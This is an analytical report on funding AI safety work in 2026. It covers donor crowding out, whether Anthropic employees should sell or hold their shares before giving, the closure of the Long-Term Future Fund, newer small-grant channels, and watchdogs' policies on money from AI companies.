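*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects to splitting on other grounds. It argues that the adversarial approach is unnecessary while nobody is exploiting the large funder's generosity, and that Good Ventures' far greater wealth should affect what counts as its fair share. Splitting in proportion to budgets would be very different from paying half each. If a funder with $1 billion a year and a donor with $200,000 shared a $1 million gap this way, the donor would owe about $200.

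Many organisations limit one funder's share of their income, and this can make a small donor's gift attract money from a large funder instead of crowding it out. Suppose a policy group wants $2 million and won't take more than half its income from Coefficient Giving. If other donors give $600,000, Coefficient Giving can give at most $600,000. Another $200,000 from a small donor lets Coefficient Giving add $200,000, so the group gains $400,000. Coefficient Giving's extra money comes out of its other grants, so the small donor shouldn't count all of it as new. Once other donors give $1 million, the group can reach its full budget, and a further $200,000 only lets Coefficient Giving give $200,000 less.

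Matching changes less than it seems to if the matching donor would have given the money anyway. A donor who promises to match gifts up to $1 million, but will give the full million regardless, has not given anyone else a reason to contribute. Other donors can ask what will happen to any unclaimed money, since the match adds little if that money would go to an equally good charity.

### What economists have measured

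Economists have mostly studied crowding out in the other direction, asking whether private donors give less when a government gives more. In the classic theory, people care only about the charity's total funding and treat taxes as a substitute for donations, so they cut their giving by a dollar for each dollar of government money. In practice, many donors have less reason to cut back, because they get what economists call a warm glow from contributing personally, which they don't get from someone else's gift.

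*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) examines tax returns from 8,062 US charities between 1985 and 2002. Most provided social services, housing, food or legal help. Simply comparing grants with donations would mislead, because an event such as a hurricane can raise both. Andreoni and Payne therefore used statistical instruments to isolate changes in grants that are unrelated to a charity's popularity. In an earlier study, Payne estimated crowding out at zero with a simple method and about 50% with an instrument.

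In one study, a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations to a charity by $727. The drop occurred because the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which lost it $772 in donations. The grant's direct effect on donors was to raise their giving by $45. After counting the money saved on fundraising, the charity was only $410 better off.

Many earlier studies, however, found little crowding out, and some found that grants attracted donations. Andreoni and Payne's results depended on which charities they included. When they changed the sample, donors' direct reactions accounted for up to 30% of the crowding out. Leaving out charities that reported fundraising costs in only one year also changed the main estimates greatly.

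A donor to AI safety shouldn't treat 73% as the chance that Coefficient Giving would have filled a gap. The households in the study often didn't know about the grants, whereas a professional grantmaker reads the applicant's budget and asks who else is paying. A large funder could therefore respond much more strongly to a small gift than a household does to a government grant.

The study is more useful for predicting what happens after a large funder arrives, but its estimate doesn't scale up to very large grants. The average charity in the data received $787,000 a year in private donations, so a $10 million grant could not have reduced those donations by $7.27 million. The finding about fundraising is the part most likely to carry over. If a $200,000 gift lets a director stop applying for grants, the charity may lose later income but gain time for its work, which could be a good trade for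 a research group with four staff.

Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. A private donor could do something similar by asking a group to finish the grant applications it has already started. The donor would also learn whether a large funder was willing to pay.

Donors' other motives affect which remedies will work. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali said that some people give partly to be seen as altruistic. He mentioned research suggesting that funders could divide a large group of donors into small teams that support similar charities, and coordinate with the teams instead of each donor. This approach might suit Anthropic's staff better than it did GiveWell's scattered donors, because the staff know each other and often share an employer's matching scheme.

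### Patient and impatient funders

When donors differ in patience, they can also crowd each other out across time. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell argued that a patient funder who shares a cause with others has to consider how his spending schedule will change theirs. AI safety donors who care equally about the future may still act as if they differ in patience, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 gives little weight to spending in 2032.

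In a simple example, two funders support the same work over two years, with logarithmic returns and no investment growth. The impatient funder has $8 million and values the second year half as much as the first. The patient funder has $2 million and values both years equally. If the impatient funder controlled all $10 million, it would spend $6.7 million in the first year and $3.3 million in the second. If the patient funder controlled it all, it would spend $5 million in each year.

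The patient funder saves all of its $2 million for the second year, hoping to even out the spending. But the impatient funder expects this, so it spends $6.7 million in the first year and leaves only $1.3 million for the second. The combined spending then follows exactly the schedule the impatient funder wanted, so the patient funder's saving has no effect on its timing.

The result depends on each funder's share of the money. If each has $5 million, the impatient funder spends it all in the first year and the patient one spends it all in the second, which gives the patient funder the even schedule it wanted. If the impatient funder has $6 million and the patient one has $4 million, they spend $6 million in the first year and $4 million in the second, which is between their two ideals. The patient funder's saving starts to affect the schedule only when the impatient funder has no money left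 to move to the first year.

Trammell found that impatient funders have this general kind of first-mover advantage. He also showed that models that assume all funders are equally patient can be badly misleading, because relaxing that assumption changes the outcome substantially. In the example, the patient funder gives nothing in the first year even if the impatient one values the second year 90% as much as the first.

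The strongest reason for a small donor to wait is still that impatient funders eventually run out of money. That reason is hard to apply to AI safety in 2026, because the money available is expected to grow. Many of Anthropic's donors will give late, whether or not they are patient, because of lock-ups and busy schedules, and Coefficient Giving is already spending sooner because it expects new money. A small donor who also saves would be adding money to the years that other people are likely to fund best.

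Funding could also become scarcer. If AI shares crashed, or if funders with short timelines spent most of their money by 2028 and AGI had not arrived, a donor who had kept $200,000 in safe assets could do unusually valuable work with it. A donor saving for this possibility should hold assets that would keep their value in a crash, because AI shares would fall at the same time as other donors' fortunes.

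## Selling AI company shares to give now, or holding them

Many AI safety donors hold their wealth in shares of the companies whose technology worries them. An Anthropic engineer who plans to give $1 million in shares can sell them and donate the money now, sell them and invest the money elsewhere to donate later, or keep them. If the engineer keeps them, the size of the eventual gift will depend on the price of that one company's shares.

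### The case for selling

In September 2025, Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez published *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a post for people who owned shares in frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable models, and planned to donate some of them to reduce AI risk. Eth and Perez advised them to sell most of the shares they planned to donate and give the money away now. They were somewhat confident in this advice, and acknowledged that they had written a one-sided post because they expected readers to know the case for holding already.

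They argued first that AI safety donors' wealth is too concentrated in the same assets. They put these donors' combined wealth at tens of billions of dollars and thought that, apart from Moskovitz's fortune, most of it was in Anthropic and other AI companies. If those shares rose, many donors would have more to give at the same time, so there would be more competition to fund good projects. Stan warns that because independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, a crash would shrink many watchdogs' budgets at once.

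Holding AI company shares can be a bad plan when donors' wealth is correlated, even if the shares are an excellent investment. The table shows a hypothetical small donor who can give today or a year from now, with logarithmic returns to giving. All the numbers are invented.

| Outcome after a year | Chance | Value of shares | Other donors' funding | Good done by holding (giving now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
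| Boom | 25% | × 5 | × 3 | 1.67 |
| Steady growth | 50% | × 1.5 | × 2 | 0.75 |
| Crash | 25% | × 0.3 | × 1 | 0.30 |

On average the shares double in value, but holding them does 13% less good than giving now, because the donor has the most money in the boom, when a dollar achieves only a third as much.

The cost of influencing policy may rise too. Eth and Perez estimated that AI safety advocates spent about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Opponents of AI regulation had just announced plans to spend over $100 million. Many of these opponents own AI shares or cryptocurrency, so a boom would give both sides more money for lobbying. Eth and Perez also expected money to matter less once voters care strongly about AI, because politicians would then follow public opinion more closely.

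Early grants can also grow in value, by helping organisations expand and advocates build relationships. Eth and Perez compared early AI policy successes with the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957, which prepared the way for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965, and with Social Security, which also began modestly. These examples show that small beginnings can matter, but they are a poor guide to the average grant because people tend to forget the small programmes that never grew.

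Finally, the shares will probably rise fastest if AI advances fastest. In that case, AGI is likely to arrive soon, leaving donors little time to spend the gains, and they will wish they had spent more beforehand. If AGI takes decades, donors will have plenty of time, but the shares will probably rise more slowly.

### Learning before giving

One commenter replied that donors will be wiser in a year, and may then regret what they funded. An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter:

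1. A donor thinks $1 for a project now does as much good as $1.70 for the same project in a year. If the later money had to go to that project, waiting would make sense only with a return above 70%.
2. The donor may find a better project during the year. Having $1.40 to spend freely is therefore as good as having $1.70 for the original project.
3. The donor should wait if the expected return is above 40%.

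Being free to change projects makes each later dollar worth about 1.21 times as much (1.70 ÷ 1.40). A one-in-five chance of finding a project roughly twice as good would justify that premium. A smaller premium makes sense for a donor who has studied the field for years and has a clear favourite.

But some of the learning comes only from making grants. If waiting alone provides half of the 21% premium, the required return rises from 40% to 54%. A donor who is unsure what to fund could give a tenth of the money now, to grants that would help them find out, and decide about the rest later.

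### Shares that multiply

If AI investments grew 10 to 100 times, as MacAskill and Davidson consider plausible, they would easily beat the commenter's 40%. On Forethought's podcast, the two also discussed a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" during an intelligence explosion. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions could use AI systems as cheap researchers to speed up work on biodefence, information security or interpretability.

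Those bargains help only donors who can still influence events. Mowshowitz objects that by then people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be winning with plenty of funding and few important decisions left. Carol N doubts that anyone should wait for better AI and then hand it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which looks a lot like letting AI take over.

Part of the disagreement is about what the money is for. In a later comment, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. Donors may see more clearly how to do that once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has much less reason to accept his argument for holding shares.

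### Whether money was the limit

Another commenter doubted that a shortage of cash was holding AI safety back. They argued that Coefficient Giving could probably have spent ten times as much already, but was too risk-averse and bad at expanding its grantmaking. The commenter saw no special reason for this to change within one or two years.

The first half of this argument has held up better than the second. Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its AI commitments in 2026 without waiting for Anthropic to go public, so it had money available. But it also removed some of its own limits within about a year, which makes the prediction look too pessimistic.

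A field can have a rich main funder and still leave people short of money. One person in the discussion had stopped working on AI safety because many nonprofit jobs paid under $120,000, too little for someone with expensive health problems who planned to raise children in San Francisco. A grantmaker replied that some grantees had lived on $2,000 a year. One had received £10,000 for six months of study and later wrote one of the most popular research posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The two disagreed about whether to raise salaries or support more people, but either would have used extra money in 2025. An employee with $200,000 in shares could have paid for several such grants, whatever was slowing down the largest funder.

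### What happened to the shares in 2026

Anthropic's value rose from about $300 billion in December 2025, the figure used in the debate about Kaufman's post, to $380 billion in February 2026. When it went public in November, it was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share and $2.01 trillion at the first trade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

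These figures imply about 18 billion shares, well above the 13.4 billion outstanding, probably because they include shares that people can still obtain through stock options and similar rights. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include such shares too, so the $1.5 trillion can fairly be compared with the earlier valuations.

The company's value rose fivefold from December, while AI safety giving grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3. If returns to giving are logarithmic, $100,000 in shares would have done 1.5 to 2 times as much good at the listing as a year earlier.

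Choosing another date in November hardly changes the result. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, reported that the shares had fallen below the offer price by 24 November. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, reported that they had rallied 34% in a week by 2 December. With the same share count, the company was worth about 4.4 times its December 2025 value at the low of $73.85, and 6.4 times at the 30 November close.

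But most employees couldn't have sold in December 2025. Their main chance came in late February, when Anthropic let staff sell shares at the $380 billion valuation. The shares they kept had roughly quadrupled in value by the listing. Employees who sold in February would have given the money in 2026, after funding had already jumped to about $1.85 billion. Under logarithmic returns, selling would have been the better choice only if funding reaches about $7.3 billion in the year when those who held their shares give. That is well above the $4.5 billion in the illustrative forecast for 2029, so the advice to sell looks even worse for these employees.

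### What the comparison leaves out

A company's value can rise faster than its share price because it may issue new shares to investors and staff. This is called dilution. If new shares issued since December 2025 make up 20% of the company, each old share rose fourfold instead of fivefold, and the advantage of holding shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.6 times.

Tax can further reduce the benefit of holding shares. Suppose an employee has already paid income tax on $100,000 of shares. If the employee sells them immediately, there is no gain to tax. If the shares rise to $500,000 and the employee sells them to pay for political work, a 30% tax on the gain leaves $380,000. Giving the shares directly to a charity avoids this tax, so it mainly affects donors who want to fund something other than a charity.

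The lock-up matters more, since most insiders can't sell at the higher price and donate the proceeds until spring 2027 at the earliest. By then, more of their colleagues' money may have reached the field, so each extra dollar would do less good. For someone who could have sold at a $300 billion valuation and given in 2025, a fivefold gain makes up for this only if the field receives no more than $2.8 billion a year. If it receives $4.5 billion, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion for holding to break even, assuming no dilution.

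A shareholder who waits a year to give also loses the year of work that the money would have funded. If a grant in 2025 was worth 1.5 times as much as the same grant a year later, because it let an organisation hire sooner, then waiting had no advantage on the lower estimate.

The actual year closely resembled the boom in the invented table, with shares up fivefold and funding up about threefold. A donor who gave that boom a 25% chance would have been right to sell, even though holding turned out better. Holding would have been the better bet for a donor who gave the boom more than about a 37% chance and kept the ratio between the other two outcomes' probabilities the same. Eth and Perez gave no probabilities, so one good year for Anthropic isn't enough to conclude that they were wrong.

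A repeat would require a much larger rise in dollars. A fivefold increase from the 30 November close would make Anthropic worth $9.6 trillion, nearly twice the $5.1 trillion The Straits Times gives for Apple, currently the most valuable company in the S&P 500. A tenfold increase, the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range, would take it to about $19 trillion. People who doubt that such growth is possible have a stronger reason to sell in 2027 than they had in 2025, because the shares already cost far more and most of the founders' and employees' giving is still to come.

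### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. For example, a donor worried about climate change might own oil shares to have more money if the world burns more oil than expected. Similarly, a donor who holds AI shares could fund more safety work if AI advances dangerously fast.

The strategy works if a dollar also does more good in the bad case. If R is the growth of the investment and V is the good that each dollar does when the donor spends it, the expected good per dollar invested is

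E(R × V) = E(R) × E(V) + Cov(R, V)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when high returns tend to come at times when money is especially useful. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares triple if progress is fast and stay flat if it is slow, while another investment doubles either way. Both double on average, but they can do different amounts of good:

| Good done by a dollar if progress is fast | If progress is slow | Expected good from AI shares | Expected good from the other investment |
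|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

In the first row, fast progress makes safety work more urgent and few other donors get richer. In the second, new donors' money offsets the greater urgency. In the third, which is the case Eth and Perez fear, there is so much new money or so little time that a dollar does less good in the dangerous case. They accepted mission hedging as a reason to own some AI shares, but suspected that AI safety donors as a group had hedged too much.

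Hedging therefore suits projects that other AI shareholders avoid. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If Anthropic's shares rose sharply, such a group would need more money but might get few new donors, so it is close to the first row. An evaluation group popular with Anthropic's staff could easily be in the third row.

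The donor also needs time to use the money. If the share price rises two years before the danger peaks, the donor can sell and fund two years of work. If it rises only two months before, or during a lock-up, when the donor can't sell, the hedge fails even though the prediction behind it was correct.

Anthropic shares may be the wrong hedge. One commenter suggested that if Anthropic is the most responsible developer, the world needs donations less when it leads the race. If Meta, xAI or a Chinese company pulled ahead, safety work might become more urgent just as Anthropic's shares fell. Shares in a chipmaker that supplies many developers would be a better hedge against fast progress by any developer. This reasoning depends on trusting Anthropic, so someone who considers its lead just as dangerous has no reason to switch.

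Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI accelerates the problem. Buying new shares from a company gives it money for development, but keeping shares already owned doesn't. Heavy selling by many insiders could lower the price at which the company sells new shares, but for one employee with $1 million, the effect is too small to decide whether to sell.

### Tender offers and swaps

Employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell their shares. A tender offer lets them sell to approved buyers at a set price for a limited time. A commenter on Kaufman's post noted that OpenAI's staff had recently sold $6.6 billion of shares. One OpenAI shareholder used a tender offer to sell $200,000 more than planned after reading a similar appeal to give soon.

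A donor may not be able to sell as many shares as they want in a tender offer. In Anthropic's sale of February 2026, staff reportedly sold about $5 billion of shares, each limited to $10 million before tax. Their donor-advised funds could sell only $250 million in total, although they wanted to sell more. A donor who expects another offer should decide in advance how much to sell, and count any shares the rules prevent them from selling as money for later years.

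Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on the stock market as their lock-up ends. It could have ended later for some of them. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual, and also letting existing shareholders sell in the offering itself.

Donors have also looked for ways to give before they can sell. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* describes an employee who wants to fund the training programme MATS immediately. An outside donor who has cash and wants Anthropic shares would pay the charity now and take over the employee's financial interest in some shares. Anthropic showed little interest, according to a note on the proposal from April 2025.

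A simpler version needs no transfer of shares. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that one donor give to AI safety now in exchange for a second donor's promise to support the first donor's preferred cause later. The first donor risks the second losing the money or breaking the promise. The post also suggests borrowing against future giving, but before the listing, employees' contracts reportedly ruled out loans secured by their shares. An unsecured loan would leave the employee in debt if the share price collapsed.

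### Keeping some exposure to AI

An owner who expects AI shares to rise can sell shares in one company and buy shares in several others. Eth and Perez suggested listed companies such as Nvidia and Google, whose shares an investor can sell on any trading day. Spreading the money reduces the owner's risk from one company falling behind, but not from a crash across the whole industry.

One commenter thought that public shares needn't perform worse. An investor who bought Nvidia in January 2021, and matched their own money with an equal loan at 5.5% interest, would have earned about 120% a year, or roughly 40 times the original money by the time of the discussion. A mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, with the same borrowing, would have returned about 64% a year. The commenter admitted choosing the companies with hindsight. Borrowing this much is also a poor choice for money that a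 charity is counting on, since the investor loses everything if the shares halve soon after the purchase.

Anthropic's listing weakens one argument for switching, because its shares will be as easy to sell as Nvidia's once the lock-up ends. The argument for holding shares in more than one company remains, because someone whose salary, savings and planned donations all depend on Anthropic could lose all three at once.

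### Where the money can go after a sale

Eth and Perez advised against putting the proceeds into a donor-advised fund unless the owner is sure they will give only to 501(c)(3) charities, because money in the fund can't pay for political work. They considered the best political opportunities substantially more effective than the best charities, even after accounting for the lost tax benefits.

An employer's matching scheme can raise that hurdle a lot. With a three-to-one match, donating $200,000 in shares gives a charity $800,000. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could give only $130,000 to political work, assuming the deduction saves 35% and ignoring tax on the sale. The political work would have to do about six times as much good per dollar, compared with about 1.5 times without the match. The match reportedly covers at most half of an early employee's shares. An early employee who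 wants to support both could use the full match for charities and sell some of the remaining shares for politics.

Selling doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, turns down personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Both rules depend on who the donor is or where they work, so an employee who has sold every share may still be unable to give to some watchdogs. Epoch AI, however, accepts money from the companies themselves, so it is worth asking the intended recipient about its policy before selling.

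## Small and independent projects when large funders arrive

A project is displaced when it loses money, staff or attention because larger funders have entered its field. This can happen even while the field's total funding grows. The supply of small AI safety grants grew in 2026, but one of the best-known funds for them closed, and many of the new grants go to a different kind of applicant. Some projects also do work that the incoming donors may not want to fund at all.

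### How a richer field can hurt a small project

Small grants are a poor use of a large funder's time. A grantmaker who gives out $30 million in a working year of 1,800 hours averages almost $17,000 an hour. If a $25,000 grant takes ten hours to assess, that is $2,500 an hour, so the grant must do nearly seven times as much good per dollar as the grantmaker's average grant to be worth the time.

People who make small grants say that large funders avoid such grants. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), lists minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars among the obstacles applicants face elsewhere. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that large institutions often can't assess grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively. Both groups were describing their own niche, so they had a reason to stress the gap. Coefficient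 Giving does make some small grants, the smallest about $12,000, but its average grant has grown. By Manifund's count, public grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund averaged $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. The public list is incomplete for 2026, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Small projects can lose staff to organisations that pay more. If a group pays two researchers $80,000 each and a richer organisation offers them $150,000 each, matching the offers would add $140,000 to a $160,000 payroll. The evidence that this is happening is circumstantial. BlueDot, the training organisation, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three AI safety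 calls that year, although it had promised decisions on two of them by summer. The departure may have caused the delay. Neither case involves a small project or shows that anyone moved for higher pay.

Small donors may also leave because they think the field no longer needs them. We can check this roughly using data from Manifund, a platform where anyone can fund a public proposal. Its projects received about $6 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. One large fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, gave $1.75 million of the 2025 total and $2.77 million of the 2026 total. Everyone else gave about $4.3 million in each period, so there is no sign that small donors have left in large numbers, though some of that money came from rich donors.

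But small donors have lost some convenient ways to give. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the fund is no longer on Giving What We Can's donation platform. Longview's remaining private funds are for people who give more than $100,000.

A dominant group of funders can also decide what counts as good work. Transformer points out that many of the organisations that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. Billions of dollars from those staff would make that worldview even more prominent. The best evidence of such an effect so far concerns individual organisations. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists its regrantors' gifts and their reasons for making them. Two regrantors gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong,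 partly because it has trouble getting money from the usual funders. Another made a similar remark about groups that introduce newcomers to AI safety. These comments show that some groups depend on donors with unusual tastes, but they don't show that the usual funders are wrong about those groups.

Established organisations can influence these decisions too. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants with disputed benefits and harms. SFF's organisers say these organisations cannot approve or veto grants, but a newcomer with an unpopular idea might still worry about what older groups say about its application.

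### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Many researchers and organisations got their first money there. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* reports that it funded 34 of 211 applications in 2020. It grew quickly after that, and in the years up to 2024 it gave $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. It made only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and closed in August 2026.

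The fall may have happened because the LTFF depended on the spare time of a few people with other jobs. *Reflections on my time* describes managers who generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund and often left to concentrate on their main work. The rise in other funders' spending is a less likely cause, because most of it came a year later. A shortage of money doesn't explain the fall, because the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it gave away in 2025.

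Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was closing because he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more useful. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share applications and split the cost of grants.

Legal limits also frustrated Parikh. Some of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy. These grants took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity. He noticed that he was shaping his choices around what the charity could easily handle.

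Parikh also thinks the field needs people who notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them. He disagreed with the common view that it mainly needs more hours of grant evaluation. He thinks full-time grantmaking is poor preparation for spotting and acting on such ideas because it leaves little time for building organisations or doing technical work.

Competition for people seems to have hurt the LTFF more than competition for money. None of the reasons above is that large funders took its donors or applicants. But Parikh noted that other funders had set up high-volume programmes since 2017, which made leaving easier, and the richer field gave the managers better things to do.

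About $2.8 million of the remaining balance went to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. One commenter replied that bias in choosing recipients matters more than fees, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

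The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a successor. Its design is almost the opposite of what Parikh recommends. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and it typically makes grants below $150,000 and takes applications at any time. By 1 November it had published no grants, and it warned applicants on its form of replies slower than the usual six to eight weeks. Giving What We Can decided that it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF to judge the new fund, which has a different team and scope. A donor should treat the fund as a promising start-up rather than a continuation of the LTFF.

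### Where the small grants went

BlueDot now makes by far the most small grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total, all but 27 of them in 2026. Its rapid grants, which pay for things like travel, computing and events, totalled $50,000 when it published *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, and now total 86 times as much. The table uses the later figures in BlueDot's *Grants*, which also include its newer programmes for media work and new projects.

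| Source of grants | Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 2017–2026 | Over 820 | Just under $35 million | $43,000 |
| BlueDot, rapid grants | Mostly 2026 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| BlueDot, larger grants | Mostly 2026 | 114 | $7.6 million | $67,000 |
| Manifund's regrantors | 2023–2026 | 331 | $5.1 million | $15,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | Mid-2026 | 33 | $1 million | $30,000 |

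Small grants have therefore moved to other funders, and there are more of them than before. Even without its rapid grants, BlueDot made 114 grants in about a year, within the LTFF's old range of 100 to 200, and spent more on them. Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, 82 of them under $10,000.

But the move left a gap in 2025. The LTFF had almost stopped making grants, and BlueDot's 27 grants before 2026 totalled only $12,012. Manifund made 144 grants in 2025, and Coefficient Giving still ran a programme for people changing careers, which it handed to BlueDot in September 2026. So an independent researcher who needed $40,000 in 2025 still had places to apply, but fewer than in 2024 or 2026.

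The typical recipient has also changed. Of BlueDot's 114 larger grants, 84 helped people move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and only 19 started new projects. BlueDot tells applicants in *Rapid Grants* that they have a better chance if they belong to its community or are active in the wider field. These grants are more useful to somebody leaving a software job than to a researcher who has worked independently on AI safety for three years and needs a fourth year's salary. That researcher would probably do better with the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund or Lightcone Commons.

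Many good small projects still go without money. Grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its $1 million round and funded 33, or 6%. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects they liked got nothing from the round. Funding 58 more projects at the same average size would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. The reviewers may have been generous with their endorsements, but this sum is too small for a shortage of money in the field to explain why the projects went unfunded.

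Two funders have found ways to make quick grants before a slower decision. SFF gives about 40 people, called speculators, a combined budget of roughly $20 million. SFF (2025) explains the system with an example:

1. A speculator with a budget of $200,000 recommends $50,000 for a project, which can get the money within weeks.
2. SFF's next full round evaluates the grant. If that round recommends $120,000 for the project, the project gets another $70,000. If it recommends only $30,000, the project keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.
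3. SFF refills the speculator's budget according to how highly the round valued the grant. In the example the refill is $99,000, so the speculator now has $249,000 to recommend.

This rewards people for finding good projects early. It also rewards them for guessing what later evaluators will like, so a speculator who supports projects those evaluators dislike will gradually have less to give.

Lightcone Commons, which expected to direct about $45 million in its first round, has a similar system. Someone with a special budget can give a project $10,000 immediately. If the next round funds the project, the first $10,000 of that award repays the budget. *Lightcone Commons* describes this as a way to insure projects against getting nothing in the round. No funder or evaluator on the platform can block another funder's grant, which should help unpopular projects.

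Speed matters a lot to a project with three months of money left. BlueDot decides on rapid grants in about five days. SFF closed its 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of SFF's recommenders complained that the process is slow and bad for applicants, but judged the final choices moderately good.

These channels are less independent of each other than they look. The three reviewers named in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* are all Manifund regrantors, and five of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators appear on SFF's list of speculators. Much of the money also comes from the same rich people. Coefficient Giving has given BlueDot $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz support both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Rejections from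 three channels may therefore reflect the views of only a handful of people.

### Groups that want AI development stopped

Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI, because people in the AI industry may prefer charities whose work suits their interests, such as evaluations that feed into Anthropic's safety policy. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

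Elmore offers a less sinister explanation for the refusal in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, where she writes that many common sources of charitable money exclude her group because it is political. This can't fully explain the refusal, because some of the group's work is fit for charitable funding. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group for raising public awareness and involving local communities.

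A grantmaker may also think that campaigning for a pause won't work. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic, has argued for getting companies to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Someone who holds that view would turn down PauseAI US for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's share price. The refusal alone isn't enough to tell whether Elmore is right about the motives behind it.

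Owning AI shares doesn't always lead people to avoid such groups. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Transformer also expects industry-friendly groups that oppose regulation to receive little money from Anthropic's staff, so they won't necessarily favour whatever raises the company's profits.

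Under every explanation, a group campaigning for a pause would probably get a smaller share of the new money than a technical research group, and that matters more to a donor deciding where to give than the motive behind it. Other sources of funding are also fairly small. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025, totaling $7.08 million, and a donor with $200,000 could match its grant to PauseAI US.

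### Rules about AI company money

Watchdogs have the opposite problem, because Anthropic's staff may want to fund them. An evaluator that depends on their money could find it harder to publish bad news about Anthropic, even if nobody applies pressure. Its reputation could suffer either way. A commenter quoted in Transformer warned that critics could easily portray such groups as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders.

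METR's stated rule bars donations from AI companies and their executives, but would let it accept one from an engineer it doesn't work with. METR told Transformer that it has generally been much stricter in practice, and has declined donations to protect its actual and perceived impartiality.

The Astralis Foundation has the broadest rule. It refuses money from governments, from political parties active in AI policy, and from major AI companies and their staff. The rule can also help the groups Astralis funds, because a think tank that wants no connection with AI companies can accept an Astralis grant without investigating dozens of individual donors.

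Epoch AI does take money from AI companies. Its conflict of interest is less direct than METR's would be, because it mainly measures AI progress and doesn't approve safety plans. Still, a company that pays Epoch AI has an interest in which capabilities Epoch measures and how it presents the results. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company staff when Transformer checked in March 2026.

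In the illustrative forecast, Anthropic's founders and employees supply about 80% of new AI safety money. A group with a strict policy of refusing all money from them would have to compete for staff with organisations that accept it. Donors without ties to the industry are therefore more valuable to strict groups than to others. Those donors also have a reason to ask whether a group's policy covers money that reaches it through a pooled fund.

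In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced its own rule that it will give away its shares in AI and biosecurity companies. The Against Malaria Foundation, which gets the shares by default, reports that Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

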